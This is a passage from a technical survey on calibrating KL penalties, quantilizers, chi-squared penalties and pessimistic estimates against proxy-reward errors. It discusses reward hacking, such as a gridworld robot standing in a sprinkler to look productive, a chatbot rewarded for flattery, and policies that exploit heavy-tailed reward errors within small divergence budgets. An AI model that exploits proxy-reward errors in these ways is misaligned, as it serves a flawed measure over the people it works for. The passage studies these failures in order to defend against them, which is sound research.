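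*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) removes this dependence by replacing each reply's score with its rank u among the base policy's replies to the same prompt. If ties are negligible, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model, so the first three rows of the table always apply. Z is then β(e^(1/β) − 1), and a given β means the same thing in chat as in programming.

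The optimal policy then resembles best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. With the logarithm of the rank as the reward, the match is exact, since

exp(ln u/β) = u^(1/β),

and this is the best-of-n formula with n − 1 = 1/β, apart from a constant. Best-of-10 is therefore also the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/9, for a reward equal to ln u.

Ranks are also much easier to estimate than Z. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because rare high scores dominate the average. Their experiments with ranks used 1 to 20 reference replies per prompt. On programming problems, a model trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases on average, up from 20.9% before training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of replies, reached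 30.2%.

QRPO's ranks don't show how much better one reply is than another. When all the replies to a prompt are about equally good, their raw scores are close together, and training on those scores with an ordinary KL penalty leaves the model almost unchanged. The ranks still run from 0 to 1, so with β = 0.1 the optimal policy moves 1.3 nats in response to differences that may be noise. QRPO makes β easier to interpret as a distance, but that distance no longer reflects how much the replies to each prompt differ in quality.

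### Budgets, weights and the gaps between them

A KL budget limits how far a policy can diverge from the base policy. Korbak and colleagues describe the penalty weight β as determining how much reward justifies a given departure. β is the Lagrange multiplier for the budget constraint, so to maximize expected reward with a divergence of at most ε, designers can maximize E[r] − β · KL and choose the β at which the optimal policy's divergence is exactly ε.

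This β is also the rate at which the best possible mean reward rises as the budget grows. In the example with evenly spread rewards, β = 0.1 gives a divergence of 1.30 nats, and another tenth of a nat would raise the mean reward by about 0.01. For small β in that example, the mean reward is about 1 − β and the divergence is about ln(1/β) − 1, so a budget of 6 nats corresponds to a β of e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009.

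Every usable KL budget has a matching β because the problem is convex. If a system flips a coin to choose between two policies, its expected reward is the average of theirs, and its KL divergence is at most the average of theirs. The best achievable reward, plotted against KL divergence, therefore rises more and more gently. At each point on this curve, a straight line touches the curve and lies above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is the matching β. *GAV* (2026) gives a short algebraic proof, which shows that any other policy's penalized score is lower than the optimal policy's by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

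Budgets beyond ln(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of taking a top-scoring action, add nothing and correspond to β = 0.

A KL budget corresponds to a particular β only for a given reward and base policy. If designers retrain the reward model, the same β may produce a different divergence, so they would need to change β to keep the same budget. Using a single β for all prompts corresponds to a budget for the average divergence, and the optimal policy diverges most from the base policy on prompts where the reward differences are largest. Setting a separate limit for each prompt would require a separate β for each.

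#### Options that a weight cannot reach

An impact weight λ also sets how much extra reward justifies one more unit of penalty, but when an agent must choose a single action, the graph of reward against penalty may have dents. In the altered three-action example, a straight line from doing nothing to the reckless action (a reward of 2 at a penalty of 3) passes through a reward of 0.67 at a penalty of 1. The modest action earns only 0.6 at that penalty, so it lies below the line and no weight selects it. A cap of 1.5 on the penalty rules out the reckless action and makes the modest one the best choice.

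Letting the agent choose at random would remove the dent, but if the cap applied to the average penalty, the agent could act recklessly half the time and do nothing the other half. Its average penalty would be 1.5 and its average reward would be 1, higher than the modest action's reward of 0.6. Designers who want the modest action therefore have to cap the penalty of each action.

KL regularization can have the same problem if a system must always take the same action. The KL divergence of a policy that always takes action a is ln(1/π₀(a)), so each action has a fixed penalty, and there may again be actions that no value of β makes best. The equivalence of budgets and weights therefore depends on the system being able to randomize among actions, as language models normally can.

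#### Why impact weights don't convert

No general formula converts an impact weight λ into a q, an n or a β. Those three settings limit how unusual an action is under the base policy, while an impact penalty depends on the action's effect on the world. An engineer who shuts down a power station for scheduled maintenance does something routine that has a large effect. If the engineer then wrote the maintenance log in verse, that would be very unusual but have almost no effect. To convert λ into the other settings, designers would need to know the impact of every action as well as how often the base policy takes it.

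An exact conversion does exist if designers build the base policy from the penalty. Suppose an agent chooses at random and maximizes

E[r − λp] − β · KL(π‖uniform),

where p is the impact penalty and the uniform policy takes every action equally often. The optimal policy is the same as under a KL penalty alone, with the same β, if the base policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−λp/β).

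In the original three-action example, where the reckless action has a reward of 1, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2 correspond to a base policy that does nothing 88% of the time, takes the modest action 12% of the time and acts recklessly 0.2% of the time. The optimal policy takes the modest action 67% of the time and the reckless one 9%. Doubling λ while keeping β fixed would change the base policy, so λ now helps define normal behavior. Designers can't use this conversion with a base policy that comes from human data, unless people happen to avoid actions in proportion to their impact in this way.

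### A KL penalty as a defense against an adversary

KL regularization can also be read as a form of pessimism about the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximizing E[r] − β · KL is the same as preparing for an imaginary opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it. The opponent lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ raises it, and must satisfy

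Σₐ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The opponent can't simply lower every reward. To lower some, it must raise others, and large reductions use up the allowance very quickly because of the exponential. The worst change it can make is

Δ(a) = β · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

so it lowers the reward of each action that the policy has made more likely and raises the reward of each action that the policy has made less likely. The average of this change under the policy is exactly β · KL, which is the penalty.

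Suppose the chatbot's proxy reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for frankness, and β is 0.455. The optimal policy flatters half the time, up from 10%. The opponent's best response lowers the reward for flattery by 0.455 · ln 5 = 0.73 and raises the reward for frankness by 0.27. Both kinds of reply are now worth 0.27, so the chatbot can't gain by changing its mix. The penalized objective is also 0.27, which is the least the policy can earn under any change the opponent could make.

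Eysenbach and Levine had proved a similar result for policies that get a bonus for entropy, or randomness, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They call the limit on the opponent's changes its "budget". In one experiment, robots learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. The robot trained without the bonus had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier, while the one trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got around it. The bonus needed a fairly large coefficient to give this protection.

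Eysenbach and Levine conclude that an entropy bonus doesn't make a policy robust with respect to the reward used in training, and their plots suggest that a larger coefficient can reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion on both points by using the KL divergence from a uniform policy instead. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same optimal policy, but the constant changes the guarantee. An entropy bonus raises the objective above the reward that the policy earns, so no guarantee of that value can hold under the unchanged reward. A KL penalty lowers the objective, so the guarantee always covers the unchanged reward.

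In principle, the equivalence extends to opponents that choose from other sets of reward functions. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible reward functions, some entropy-regularized problem has an optimal policy that is also best in the worst case over that set. However, designers must already know this policy to construct the problem.

#### What β assumes about errors in the reward

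On this reading, a larger β describes an opponent who can change the rewards more. To see how much more, suppose the proxy overstates the reward of one action by Δ and is correct about the rest. If the base policy takes that action with probability p, the guaranteed reward falls by at most

β · ln[1 + p(e^(Δ/β) − 1)].

The reduction in the guarantee is close to zero until the error Δ reaches about β · ln(1/p), then grows almost as fast as the error. For an action with a probability of one in a million and β = 0.1, the turning point is about 1.4. An error of 1 lowers the guarantee by 0.002, and an error of 3 lowers it by 1.6.

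Designers who think the proxy may overrate a one-in-a-million reply by 5 points need a β of at least 5/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.36, to keep the loss small. But choosing β this way requires them to estimate the worst error for replies they have almost certainly never seen.

A quantilizer guards against a different opponent, who can add hidden harm to any action as long as the base policy's expected harm stays within k. With k = 0.005, this opponent can give a one-in-a-million action a hidden harm of 5,000. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the guarantee starts to weaken once the error on such an action passes about 1.4. Even if designers match the quantilizer's density cap or KL divergence when they switch to a KL penalty, they replace an assumption about average harm with a much stricter one about rare, severe errors.

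## When a KL budget limits harm and when it does not

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million under the base policy. A policy can stay within a KL budget of 10 nats and still cause the catastrophe about 76% of the time. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 10 nats causes it at most about 2.2% of the time. The figures differ because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and even a very large ratio has a modest logarithm.

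### The one-in-a-million calculation

The way to make an event more likely at the lowest KL divergence is to leave everything else in its old proportions. If the event has probability p under the base policy and x under the new one, the divergence is then

x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)].

For p = 0.000001 and x = 0.76, the two terms are 10.29 and −0.34, which add up to just under 10 nats. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats has 1/q = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and multiplying p by that gives about 0.022.

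Making the catastrophe rarer under the base policy helps much less with a KL budget than with a density cap. If the base policy caused it one time in a billion, the KL budget would still allow a probability of 52%, while the quantilizer's density cap would limit it to 0.0022%.

Optimizing the proxy leads a policy to use its budget this way only if the proxy rewards the catastrophe. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the catastrophe a probability of 76% if the proxy scores it about 1.5 points above everything else. If all rewards lie within 1 point of each other, no density ratio can exceed e^(1/0.1), which is the same 22,000, so the probability is again at most 2.2%. A KL coefficient therefore offers some protection when rewards are bounded, but many reward models have no bound.

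### Heavy-tailed errors

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a common example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

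Their construction picks a large threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)),

and with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the expected reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above one million to 0.001% gives the same gain but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the tail shrank exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, reaching those two probabilities would require 9.9 and 10 nats.

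The true value V hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the base policy nearly all the time. If V is light-tailed, its average approaches the base policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result is a loss of usefulness, and also of safety if the replies with extreme errors are harmful.

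A KL coefficient β doesn't solve the problem when the reward r is heavy-tailed. The formula for the optimal policy divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy, and for such a reward Z is infinite at every β.

The result is much better when the error X is light-tailed. If the true value V is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, lowering β toward zero raises the average true value without limit. This also requires the error to be independent of the true value, as Kwa and colleagues explain.

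The same distinction applies to quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues study a system that samples from the base policy but takes only actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than it, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to the base policy's level. Taylor's bound on harm still holds at each q, but a small q no longer brings any benefit.

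#### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 passages written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama passages. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

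Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), about 0.019 points. (The paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match these inputs.) A quantilizer with the same divergence would sample from the top 1 in 630,000 replies and gain far more.

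This evidence is reassuring but limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true value is normally distributed and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad replies but has large random errors, averaging zero, on mediocre ones. Selecting for very high proxy scores then picks out overrated mediocre replies, and the average true value falls back to zero. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores decline.

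The theorem about heavy tails also shows only that bad policies exist. Training with a fixed β might not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. They worry more about a cap on KL divergence or a controller that aims for a target divergence. Under a cap, a policy that exploits errors more severely has to reduce divergence elsewhere, either by exploiting them less often or by giving up some real quality. Giving up quality loses less proxy reward.

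Designers could remove a heavy tail by clipping the reward, but that can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward itself and calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy can move but does not repair the proxy.

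### Penalizing the squared density ratio

Another option is to keep the proxy and use a stricter measure of distance. The *chi-squared divergence* averages squared changes in the density ratio:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π₀(a) · [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1]².

Adding 1 gives the *coverage coefficient* C, which is the average density ratio under the new policy. For a q-quantilizer, C is 1/q.

Both belong to the family of Rényi divergences, whose *order* sets how heavily large density ratios count. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is ln C, and at infinite order only the largest ratio matters. The table shows the maximum probability each kind of budget allows for the one-in-a-million catastrophe. A quantilizer has the same divergence at every order, so the last column applies to it.

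| Budget (nats) | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 (chi-squared) | Infinite order (density cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 6 | 48% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed Rényi budget of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, where a KL budget can fail to do so. In the experiments, higher orders reduced extreme rewards and improved the agreement between proxy and true scores. The researchers created the heavy tails themselves or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens, so the experiments show how the remedy works but not how often ordinary training needs it.

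#### Why the guarantee works

Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under any other policy is at most

ε · √C.

Designers can therefore measure the proxy's accuracy on familiar behavior and infer how accurate it will remain when the policy changes. They can't infer this from KL divergence and ε alone, because a policy with a small KL divergence can have a very large C.

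Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this fact to derive β. In a simplified version of their argument, the system maximizes

E[r] − (β/2) · χ²(π‖π₀).

Let C* be the coverage coefficient of some good policy that the designers hope to match. There are three sources of loss:

- The proxy may underrate the good policy, by at most ε√C*.
- The penalty discourages the system from adopting the good policy, which loses at most βC*/2.
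- The proxy may overrate the policy that the system chooses. If that policy has coverage C, the overrating is at most ε√C, but the penalty removes βC/2. The difference is never more than ε²/(2β), whatever C is.

The total shortfall is at most

ε√C* + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β).

The second term grows with β and the third shrinks. They balance when β = ε/√C*, which gives a total of 2ε√C*. If ε is 0.05 and C* is 25, the best β is 0.01 and the shortfall is at most 0.5.

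The calculation still needs C*, which depends on a policy that the designers haven't found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Their fallback amounts to setting β in proportion to ε and ignoring coverage. In the example, β = 0.05 raises the limit on the shortfall from 0.5 to 0.9. This comes close to a principled calibration, since designers can estimate ε before training the policy. But the estimate can miss rare cases, as can the estimate of k for a quantilizer. A one-in-a-million reply that the proxy overrates by 1,000 points adds 1 to ε².

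#### What the stricter penalty changes

Under the chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy is

π(a) = π₀(a) · max{0, (r(a) − m)/β},

where m makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio rises in a straight line with reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If rewards span a range R, the ratio is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 11, compared with 22,000 for a KL penalty.

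The stricter chi-squared penalty can also achieve a high mean reward for a given maximum density ratio. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.02 has a maximum density ratio of 10 and a mean reward of 0.933. At the same maximum ratio, the mean reward is 0.95 for a quantilizer and 0.90 for a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a base policy that takes a reliable action, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare actions are worth 1 and 0, and all other actions are worth 0. The training data contains neither rare action, and the reward model swaps their values. If the base policy takes each rare action once in 2,000 tries, a system with a KL penalty at β = 0.05 takes the bad one 96% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a chi-squared penalty at the same β. The KL penalty can also do well here if β is raised to 0.15, which gives a true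 value of 0.47, compared with 0.497 for the chi-squared penalty at 0.05. But designers would have to know to choose that larger β, and Huang and colleagues construct a harder example in which no β lets the KL penalty match their method.

They also tested a practical version, χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's usual KL penalty. They used each method to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with baseline summaries. The table gives the win rates.

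| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. But a badly chosen β or too much training does far less damage with χPO.

### Closeness in actions and closeness in states

For a system that acts over many steps, designers must also decide what the distance should compare. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated controller that gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin, while the true objective is the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Small differences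 per step also add up in the divergence, so 0.01 nats per decision comes to 10 nats over 1,000 decisions.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how much time each policy spends in each state and taking each action there, much as Kosoy's quantilal policies do. They assume that the proxy and the true objective have a correlation of ρ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. (The paper writes r for this correlation.) Measuring each kind of reward in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

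true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²].

This gives a penalty weight of √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A correlation ρ of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.6 standard deviations, and even 0.99 gives 0.14. If ρ is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true objective must rise by at least half a standard deviation. The bound gives no guarantee for a policy that visits states the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the penalties based only on differences in actions can give such a bound.

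The study compared penalties in four simulated environments and in training a chatbot. In one environment, a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
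|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Comparing states rather than actions produced nearly all the improvement in the glucose task, while most of the improvement in the gridworld came from switching from KL to chi-squared divergence. Comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because its reply doesn't affect what it sees next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

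In these experiments, the team picked the weight that did best on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers can't do this when the true reward is unknown, and that no principled method exists for choosing the assumed correlation. They instead train against the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. This yields a sharper bound, which in the example above guarantees a true gain of 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

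They then tried several correlations and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The worst case depends on the assumed correlation, so this procedure doesn't identify the real one.

Nobody can compute the density ratio over states directly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a neural network. Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that this network was undertrained and that policies still visited states the base policy never visited. Training the network longer reduced these visits. The ratio is hardest to estimate for the rare states where the penalty matters most.

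### Pessimism in best-of-n sampling

The same ideas apply when a system chooses among finished replies. Best-of-n makes no reply more than n times as likely as before, so its coverage coefficient is at most n and its average error is at most ε√n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that its shortfall relative to a good policy with coverage C* is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

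C*/n + ε√n

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. More samples make it more likely that a good reply is available, but they also find more of the reward model's mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and C* = 8, the two terms balance at about 86 samples, where each is about 0.09. No method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C*, which is about 0.03 here, and in the worst case best-of-n can't reach that level at any n.

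The proposed alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws replies from the base policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio under the chi-squared formula. The number of samples affects only how closely the system follows that formula, while β controls caution. Beyond a certain number of samples, adding more can't push performance below a fixed floor. With the right β, the method keeps the shortfall within a constant factor of the smallest possible, but that β is again ε/√C*, so designers need to know the coverage C*.

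They tested it with the language model Phi-3-Mini, using 8,192 samples for best-of-n and the best β for the pessimistic method. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on math and chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-n | MMLU: pessimism |
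|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

Many of these differences are not statistically significant. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where pessimism turned a loss into a small improvement. Huang and colleagues suspect that the benefit was small elsewhere because answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference in tasks such as judging whole proofs.

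Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this kind of pessimism holds back every unusual reply equally, including unusually good ones. They instead lower each reply's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies, and use its prediction error to measure unfamiliarity.

On GSM8K, with 512 replies per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples. Two small, newer reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series still showed the same rise and fall, and performed worse than the older OASST model.

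The strength of this penalty also has to be chosen. In a sweep on GSM8K, final accuracy rose from 72.5% when unfamiliarity made up a fifth of the score to 81.0% when it made up four-fifths, then fell to 79.8% when the system ignored the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, a harder set of reasoning problems, best-of-n fell to 1.7%. The combined score reached 11.0%, but unfamiliarity alone reached 22.1%, even though the small network had learned only from grade-school math. The best balance on GSM8K therefore probably gave the reward model far too much weight on BigBench-Hard.

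## Deriving the pessimism level from confidence bounds and ambiguity sets

A system that learns from a fixed set of records has much more data on some options than on others. A pessimistic system values each option at the bottom of the range of values that the records support. Designers can set the pessimism level statistically by choosing how often the range may miss the true value. The amount of data then determines how wide the range is.

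### Acting on a lower confidence bound

Suppose a system must choose between two options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first averaged 0.5 over 10,000 trials, and the second averaged 0.8 over 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of n independent trials exceeds the true mean by w or more is at most exp(−2nw²). Giving each option half of the total error probability δ leads to a width of

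w = √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)].

Subtracting the width from the average gives a *lower confidence bound*. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that both true means lie above their bounds.

| Option | Average | Trials | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.486 |
| Second | 0.8 | 10 | 0.429 | 0.371 |

A pessimist takes the first option. It would prefer the second once that option had been tried 19 times, if its average stayed at 0.8. But a pessimist that learns only from its own choices never tries the second option that many times, because it keeps taking the first. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that systems able to collect new data usually overrate uncertain options instead, which leads them to try those options.

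The width also gives a value for κ in the formula V̂ − κσ. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most ½, so the average of n trials has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). Using that bound as σ gives κ = √[2 ln(2/δ)], which is 2.7 for δ = 0.05. Reducing δ to one in a million only doubles κ, to 5.4. With more options, the number of options replaces the 2 inside the logarithm, so a million options at δ = 0.05 require a κ of 5.8.

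*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short proof that the rule works. If all the bounds hold, the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as any other option's. The loss from passing over another option is therefore at most that option's true value minus its lower bound. Overestimates of the remaining options don't affect this limit.

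Without pessimism, one overrated option can mislead the system. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the best option always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the data, while the others each give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If there are ten others and each has been tried once, there is a 94% chance that at least one has an average of 1. A system that picks the highest average will then choose one of these and halve its expected reward.

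Pessimism also has a drawback. Suppose each trial in the two-option example was a success or a failure. Someone who initially thought all success rates equally likely would now be 97% sure that the second option's rate is above 0.5, and would expect it to be 0.75. The pessimist gives up that expected gain to avoid a 3% chance that the rate is 0.5 or lower.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also work out how much data the rule needs. Suppose the data contain N trials of K options, and some option accounts for at least a share 1/M of them. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the rule falls short of that option by at most

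2√[M · ln(2K/δ)/N],

as long as N is at least 8M · ln(1/δ). With two options, 10,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.06 for an option that makes up half the data and 0.42 for one that makes up a hundredth. The guarantee is therefore relative to options that the data cover well. The system may do much worse than an excellent option that the records barely contain.

The formula works for any δ, but no single δ is best for all data. As the penalty grows, the rule turns into picking the option with the most trials. This works very well if an expert produced the data and took the best option more than half the time, because the expected loss then shrinks exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a penalty large enough to match this performance does badly when the best option is rarer in the data. Designers would therefore have to know how good the source of the data was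 before choosing between a large penalty and a smaller one. Apart from logarithmic factors, this problem disappears when the system has to choose in two or more different situations. In that case δ = 1/N is close to optimal however good the source was, although this value is based on the size of the dataset and not on anyone's tolerance for error.

### Decisions in sequence

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the idea to tasks with several steps. Its method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward. For each state and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, then subtracts a penalty Γ for uncertainty. In each state, it picks the action with the highest result. Because the value of each later state already includes its own penalties, a familiar action that leads to unfamiliar states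 also scores badly.

The theorem requires that, with probability 1 − δ, Γ be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. The resulting policy then falls short of the optimal one by at most

2 · (the expected sum of Γ along the optimal policy's path).

If the penalty on that path averages 0.01 over 20 steps, the loss is at most 0.4. Gaps in the data elsewhere don't change this bound. The policy can also do much better than the people or systems that produced the data, as long as they sometimes did what the optimal policy would do.

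For an explicit Γ, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. Γ is then κσ, where σ measures how little the data reveal about a combination of features, and

κ = c · d · H · √ln(2dHK/δ).

Here H is the number of steps, K is the number of recorded episodes and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. (The paper writes β for κ and ξ for δ.) The table starts from 10 features, 20 steps, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05.

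| Change | Effect on κ |
|---|---|
| δ falls from 0.05 to one in a million | × 1.3 |
| Ten times as many episodes | × 1.07 |
| Twice as many steps | × 2.04 |
| Twice as many features | × 2.04 |

The designers' tolerance for error, the one number they are supposed to supply, hardly affects the pessimism level. Their description of the task affects it much more. (More episodes raise κ slightly, but they also shrink σ, so the penalty falls overall.)

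Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant and the factor κ. This result strongly supports subtracting a multiple of σ, but it doesn't show whether that multiple should be anywhere near d · H.

Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze tasks without a fixed end, in which each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. For a given loss, their guarantee requires data in proportion to the fifth power of this horizon, so doubling the horizon requires 32 times as much data. They prove that every method needs data in proportion to at least the third power. They expect a penalty based on measured variance, together with some changes to the algorithm, to close the gap.

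*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* compares learning under a KL penalty with and without pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Both versions need data in proportion to 1/ε to get within ε of the best penalized score, whereas methods without a KL penalty typically need 1/ε². But without pessimism, the amount of data in the guarantee also includes a factor of exp[H(H + 1)/β], which is about 10 trillion with only five steps (H = 5) and β = 1. Pessimism removes this factor. These are upper limits on the data needed, so KL regularization alone may need less, but it guarantees little by itself in a long task.

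### Why experimenters use smaller penalties

Few people could use the theoretical penalties as written. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm for long tasks, the penalty for a state and action with m records is

[1/(1 − γ)] · √(L/m), with L = 2,000 · ln[2(T + 1)SA/δ],

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The algorithm divides the data into T + 1 parts and uses a new part for each round of calculation. Take a small task with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, a million records and δ = 0.05. Each part then has about 720 records. Even if a single state and action filled an entire part, its penalty would be about 680, when no policy can be worth more than 100. Every action looks worthless, and the algorithm falls back on the most common action in each state.

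The factor of 2,000 comes from the proof, which is meant to show how the loss grows with the size of the problem. The same paper's rule for a single choice among options uses ½ instead, which makes the penalty 63 times smaller. Rashidinejad and colleagues also say that splitting the data is unnecessary in practice.

The penalty is also large because it is set for the greatest possible variability. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding-style penalties "overly pessimistic" because they are calculated as if the standard deviation of outcomes could equal their whole range, H. A Bernstein-style penalty uses the variance estimated from the data. If total rewards can range from 0 to 20 but have a standard deviation of about 1, the main term of the Bernstein-style penalty is about 20 times smaller.

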